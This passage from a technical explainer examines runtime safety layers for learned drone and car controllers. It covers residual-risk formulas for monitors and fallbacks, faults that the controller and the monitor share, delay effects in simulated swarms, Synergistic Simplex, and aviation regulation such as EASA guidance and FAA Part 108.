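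LEARN would run this risk if its drones carried the same filter in flight, because training has already taught the network to choose actions that the filter allows. A runtime layer can add more when it has information the policy lacks. Lee's shield keeps a record of obstacles that have left the camera's view, and success rose most in the densest forests, from 4 of 60 missions to 28.

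## Which failures get past monitors, filters and fallbacks?

With a runtime layer switched on, a group can still have an accident in three ways. The layer may miss the danger, it may react in time but with a fallback that fails, or it may take over needlessly and cause a crash that the learned controller would have avoided. Adding these up gives the remaining risk per run:

$$R=p(1-c)+p\,c\,b+q\,f$$

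Here $p$ is the share of runs in which the learned controller would fail on its own, $c$ is the share of those failures that the layer catches in time, and $b$ is the chance that the fallback then fails. $q$ is the rate of needless takeovers per run, and $f$ is the chance that one of them causes an accident.

This example uses hypothetical values. Suppose $p$ = 10%, $b$ = 2%, $q$ = 20% and $f$ = 0.5%. With $c$ = 95%, the three terms are 0.50%, 0.19% and 0.10%, so the layer reduces the risk from 10% to 0.79%.

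| Share caught, $c$ | Missed dangers | Failed fallbacks | Needless takeovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00% | 0.18% | 0.10% | 1.28% |
| 95% | 0.50% | 0.19% | 0.10% | 0.79% |
| 98% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

Missed dangers dominate until $c$ reaches about 98%. Beyond that, a better fallback helps more than a better monitor. A more sensitive monitor also tends to raise more false alarms. If raising $c$ from 95% to 99% increased needless takeovers from one in five runs to one per run, the total would be 0.80%, no lower than before.

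The same layer can increase the risk if the controller is already good. With $p$ = 0.1% and the other values as before, the total risk is 0.107%, slightly more than without the layer, because almost all of it now comes from needless takeovers.

### Faults that the controller and the monitor share

An engineer can't measure $c$ by testing the monitor alone, because $c$ depends on why the controller fails. A monitor that is excellent at catching bad commands may be useless when it receives the same wrong data as the controller, and the two often share sensors, a position estimate, a radio and a clock.

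Suppose two drones, A and B, are flying towards each other in parallel lanes 1.5 metres apart and must stay at least half a metre apart. A's position estimate drifts sideways by 1.5 metres, away from B's lane. A's controller steers to bring the estimate back to the middle of its lane, which moves the real drone into B's lane. A's monitor uses the same estimate, so it predicts that the drones will pass 1.5 metres apart. B's controller and monitor use the estimate that A broadcasts, so they predict the same. Neither monitor raises an alarm, and the drones collide head-on.

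A second monitor using the same estimate would also miss the collision, but a sensor that measures the distance to the other drone directly could catch it. In the earlier braking example, two drones closing at 4 metres per second needed 1.2 metres to stop if both braked. Adding the required half-metre separation makes that 1.7 metres, so a sensor with a two-metre range would be just enough.

If an error shifts both drones' position estimates by 1.5 metres in the same direction, the calculated distance between them is still right, and the monitor can still predict a collision between the two. But both drones are 1.5 metres away from where they should be on the map, and may hit a wall.

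Suppose one in ten of the controller's failures comes from such a shared error, which the monitor never catches, and the monitor catches 95% of the rest. Then $c$ is 85.5%, and the remaining risk is 1.72% instead of 0.79%. Even a monitor that caught all the other failures would leave a risk of 1.28%.

A learned monitor can share representations as well as training data with the policy. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world models that, because of such sharing, a system that predicts the future and also chooses or evaluates actions can fail in both roles at once.

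Similarly, if a neural network reacts wrongly to a certain formation, every drone carrying a copy may do so at once, and every copy of the monitor may also react wrongly. A fault can also reach many robots through the radio network. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) presents a method for detecting faulty data by comparing routes through a swarm. The method assumes that the leader and at least one route to it from each robot are free of faults. The paper leaves faults that hit many robots at once to future work.

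### What each guarantee depends on

A mathematical guarantee lapses when one of its assumptions is false, even if the software runs exactly as designed.

| What goes wrong | Guarantee that lapses |
|---|---|
| The model of the robot's motion is wrong | A shield's allowed action never leads to a state with no safe action |
| Messages arrive late or not at all | A barrier filter keeps a pair of robots in the safe region |
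| A neighbour doesn't cooperate | The two robots' shares of the avoidance add up to enough |
| Wind pushes the robot | The fallback can stop from every state that the decision module accepts |
| The motors reach their limit | The robot carries out the command that the filter computed |

Wind can use up the whole safety margin of a simplex architecture. The drone in the earlier wall example needed 2.63 metres to switch safely to its fallback, assuming that the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If a gust pushes the drone towards the wall at 2 metres per second squared while it brakes, it slows at only 3 metres per second squared and needs about 4 metres.

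Motor limits matter more than they may seem to, because a quadrotor must hold up its own weight while it brakes. If its maximum thrust is $k$ times its weight and it stays level in altitude, its greatest horizontal acceleration is

$$a_{\max}=g\sqrt{k^2-1}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For $k$ = 1.5, this gives 11 metres per second squared. If a weak battery reduces the thrust by 20%, $k$ falls to 1.2 and the braking to 6.5, a loss of about 41%. From 8 metres per second, the stopping distance grows from 2.9 to 4.9 metres. A filter that still assumes the full braking will let the drone get too close.

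Some methods remove one assumption but keep another. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) describes a method that needs no radio. Instead, every robot follows rules agreed in advance and always has a planned way out. The resulting guarantee depends on every robot following the rules, so it covers the whole swarm but not a bird or a drone from another operator.

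*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones won't collide even if some are destroyed or others join during the flight. The proof assumes that every drone senses positions exactly, so the designer would have to add a margin for measurement errors.

Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down each component's assumptions, such as sensor quality, maximum delay and operating conditions, and having the component report when any of them no longer holds. If a filter detected that its neighbour data was half a second old, it could then hand over to a fallback that doesn't need the radio. This wouldn't have helped drone A, whose position estimate was wrong without any sign of a fault.

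### Late messages in a simulated swarm

Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, tested how a barrier filter behaves when its information is late. They simulated 25, 50 and 100 drones flying through a gate 2.31 metres wide. The drones followed a precomputed route field rather than a learned controller, but each drone's filter corrected its commands in the usual way.

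All the drones share one radio channel and take turns sending messages, so the time between a drone's messages grows with the size of the swarm. With 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round takes 125 milliseconds for 25 drones and 500 milliseconds for 100. The team also varied the length of a turn to separate the effect of delay from that of group size. The table shows the share of drones that came within 30 centimetres of another, which counts as a collision.

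| Time for a full round | 25 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 ms | 0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 250 ms | 7% | 48% | 95% |

When the team removed the delay but kept the measurement errors, no drones collided at any group size. The delay therefore caused the collisions, although the filter worked as designed.

The filter tries to keep the centres of two drones 70 centimetres apart, so it has a margin of 40 centimetres before a collision. A neighbour's reported position can be at most this old before the margin is gone:

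$$\alpha^*=\frac{0.40\text{ m}}{v_{\text{rel}}}$$

The first collisions happened at relative speeds of 4.0 to 5.1 metres per second, for which the formula gives a limit of 78 to 100 milliseconds. The observed limit was somewhat higher because most messages are less than a full round old.

The simulation drew a new measurement error every 10 milliseconds, so the errors largely averaged out. On a real receiver, an error lasts until the next message arrives. When errors lasted that long, 48% of the 100 drones collided at 125 milliseconds, where none had before. The limit fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds, so a designer who relied on the first test would have set it too high.

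Mikołajczyk and colleagues then tried several remedies, with turns of 5 milliseconds. The prediction methods use each neighbour's earlier messages to estimate where it is now.

| What the filter uses | Collided, 50 drones | Collided, 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Last reported position | 48% | 100% |
| Last reported position, wider separation | 63–72% | 100% |
| Prediction from the last two messages | 84% | 100% |
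| Prediction from a line through the last four | 3% | 83% |
| Prediction by a trained network | 0% | 9% |

Widening the separation made matters worse for 50 drones. The drones crowded in front of the gate had no room to spread out, so the filter had to relax its limits more often, and did so where they were closest together. Predicting from only two messages also did harm, because measurement errors made the estimated velocity unreliable.

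The trained network did best, but it slowed the 100 drones by about a quarter. It also introduced errors. With 50 drones and a round of 125 milliseconds, 0.4% of the drones collided when the network was used, and none collided without it. The team therefore recommends using prediction only when the delay is too long for the filter to handle without it. With the more realistic measurement errors, the network was no safer than the four-message line up to 250 milliseconds.

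Drones that collide in this simulation keep flying undamaged, whereas a real swarm would lose drones. The delay at which collisions begin is therefore more informative than the high percentages at longer delays. The result should still matter for learned controllers, because a barrier filter relies on neighbours' positions whatever controller it corrects. But a learned controller might keep more or less distance between drones than the route field did, which would change the delay at which collisions begin.

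Other tests with unreliable radio had milder results. In *RVC-NMPC* (2025), four simulated drones under a conventional planner coped with delays of up to 50 milliseconds and as few as 10 messages a second. *EgoSwarm* (2026) tested a policy trained on human and robot demonstrations. With 30% of the messages dropped and the rest delayed by an extra 100 milliseconds, average success on three tasks fell from 72.2% to 66.7%. If there were 30 trials per task, which would fit the percentages, the difference is five runs out of 90 and could be due to chance. The figures also measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many additional collisions the lost messages caused.

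### Synergistic Simplex

A safety layer with its own way of detecting obstacles is less exposed to the controller's errors. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, develop this idea for a single self-driving car. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a learned system drives and a simple geometric program looks for obstacles in the data from a laser scanner (lidar). The program provably detects any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

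$$y\ge kx+b_0$$

where $k$ and $b_0$ depend on the sensor and the program. Low obstacles are therefore detectable only at short range, which sets a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a halt.

Perception Simplex also brakes for obstacles beside the road, because the geometric program has no lane information. Synergistic Simplex takes the lane boundaries from the learned system. Its safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. It can also report a missed obstacle to the learned system, which can then plan a way around it.

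The team simulated a parked obstacle that the learned system fails to detect, with ten runs per case.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Route completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Synergistic Simplex was as safe as the earlier design in these runs and stopped needlessly far less often. The difference between one and seven completed routes is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten runs without a collision are too few to show that the collision rate is low. In a separate simulator, the safety layer passed the position of an obstacle in the car's lane to a planner, and the car got past it in 29 of 39 runs. The team didn't test both directions of communication in one system.

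Using learned lane boundaries creates a new route by which an error can reach the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues calculate its effect. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error alone leads to a failure, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does so when no safety layer intervenes, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If the learned system gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, the probability of a failure is

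| System | Formula | Example: $f_1=0.2$, $f_2=0.9$, $f_3=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | $f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3$ | 56% |

If only the obstacle detection is wrong, both safety designs reduce the probability of a failure to zero. The paper calls the extra risk from double errors marginal, but in this example they almost triple the probability of a failure. The overall effect depends on how often the two errors occur together.

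Errors in lane and obstacle detection may occur together more often than the word "independent" suggests. The paper calls these two functions independent because neither uses the other's output. But in the tested car, one network performs both from the same camera and lidar data, so one misleading camera image could cause both errors. The paper forbids the safety layer to use any stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because an error there could affect both layers. Errors from a shared stage can still reach the safety layer through the lane boundaries, however.

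The guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails, that the lane boundaries are correct and that obstacles either stand still or move away from the car. A drone's neighbours often move towards it, so the method would need a new proof before it could protect a drone from them.

### What standards and regulators require

ASTM International's F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance in aircraft, describes essentially the simplex architecture, with one or more trusted recovery functions as the fallback. It gives designers an accepted structure, but they still have to show that their own monitor and recovery functions work.

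Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, sorts AI systems by how much people remain involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone group that nobody can correct in time belongs at Level 3. EASA's latest final guidance, Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI (March 2024), covers only Levels 1 and 2. The agency has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

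Binding rules are further behind. EASA's first formal proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards those field-specific requirements. Developers of reinforcement-learned drone controllers therefore have draft guidance but no finished European rules.

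The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is preparing Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It published its proposal in August 2025. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* describes the rule as still under review, with a legal deadline of 7 December 2026. The final text isn't public, but a senior transport official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* expects it to stay very close to the proposal.

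The proposal includes requirements for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, but it would also change who has to give way. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except in busy controlled airspace, during take-offs and landings, and over the most densely populated areas. Otherwise, a pilot without a transmitter would have to avoid a drone that may be hard to see. If the drone's safety layer relied on the pilot giving way, it would assume the same cooperation that fails with an unfiltered neighbour. AVweb also mentions a government audit that found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

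### A safety target and the test results

US and European certification guidance for large passenger aircraft sets a target of fewer than about one catastrophic failure of each type per billion flight hours. Nobody applies that target to small racing drones, but it shows how far current tests are from aviation's strictest standard.

In the real four-drone races by Geles and colleagues, at least two of twelve flights ended in a crash. The flights totaled about three and a half minutes, so the rate was more than 30 crashes per flight hour. The runtime layer in the illustrative example would reduce the risk, but not nearly enough. If each run lasted 17 seconds, like a three-lap race, the remaining risk of 0.79% per run would mean an accident about every 36 minutes of flight.

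The simulated cars of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues come much closer, with one incident per 17.5 years of driving, or about 150,000 hours. That rate is still more than 6,000 times the aviation target, though it includes incidents that may not be catastrophic.

Aircraft manufacturers combine evidence about separate components to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, rather than relying on test flights alone. If a controller fails once in 10,000 hours and a safety layer misses one in 100,000 of those failures, the combined system fails once in a billion hours. Testing the two parts separately would take about 30,000 flight hours without a failure and 300,000 controller failures that the safety layer always catches, which is conceivable in simulation.

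But the multiplication is valid only if the layer's miss rate applies to the failures the controller actually has. Suppose one controller failure in 1,000 comes from a position error that also misleads the layer. The combined rate is then about one accident in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target. If the 300,000 tests used bad commands but correct positions, none of them would reveal the problem.
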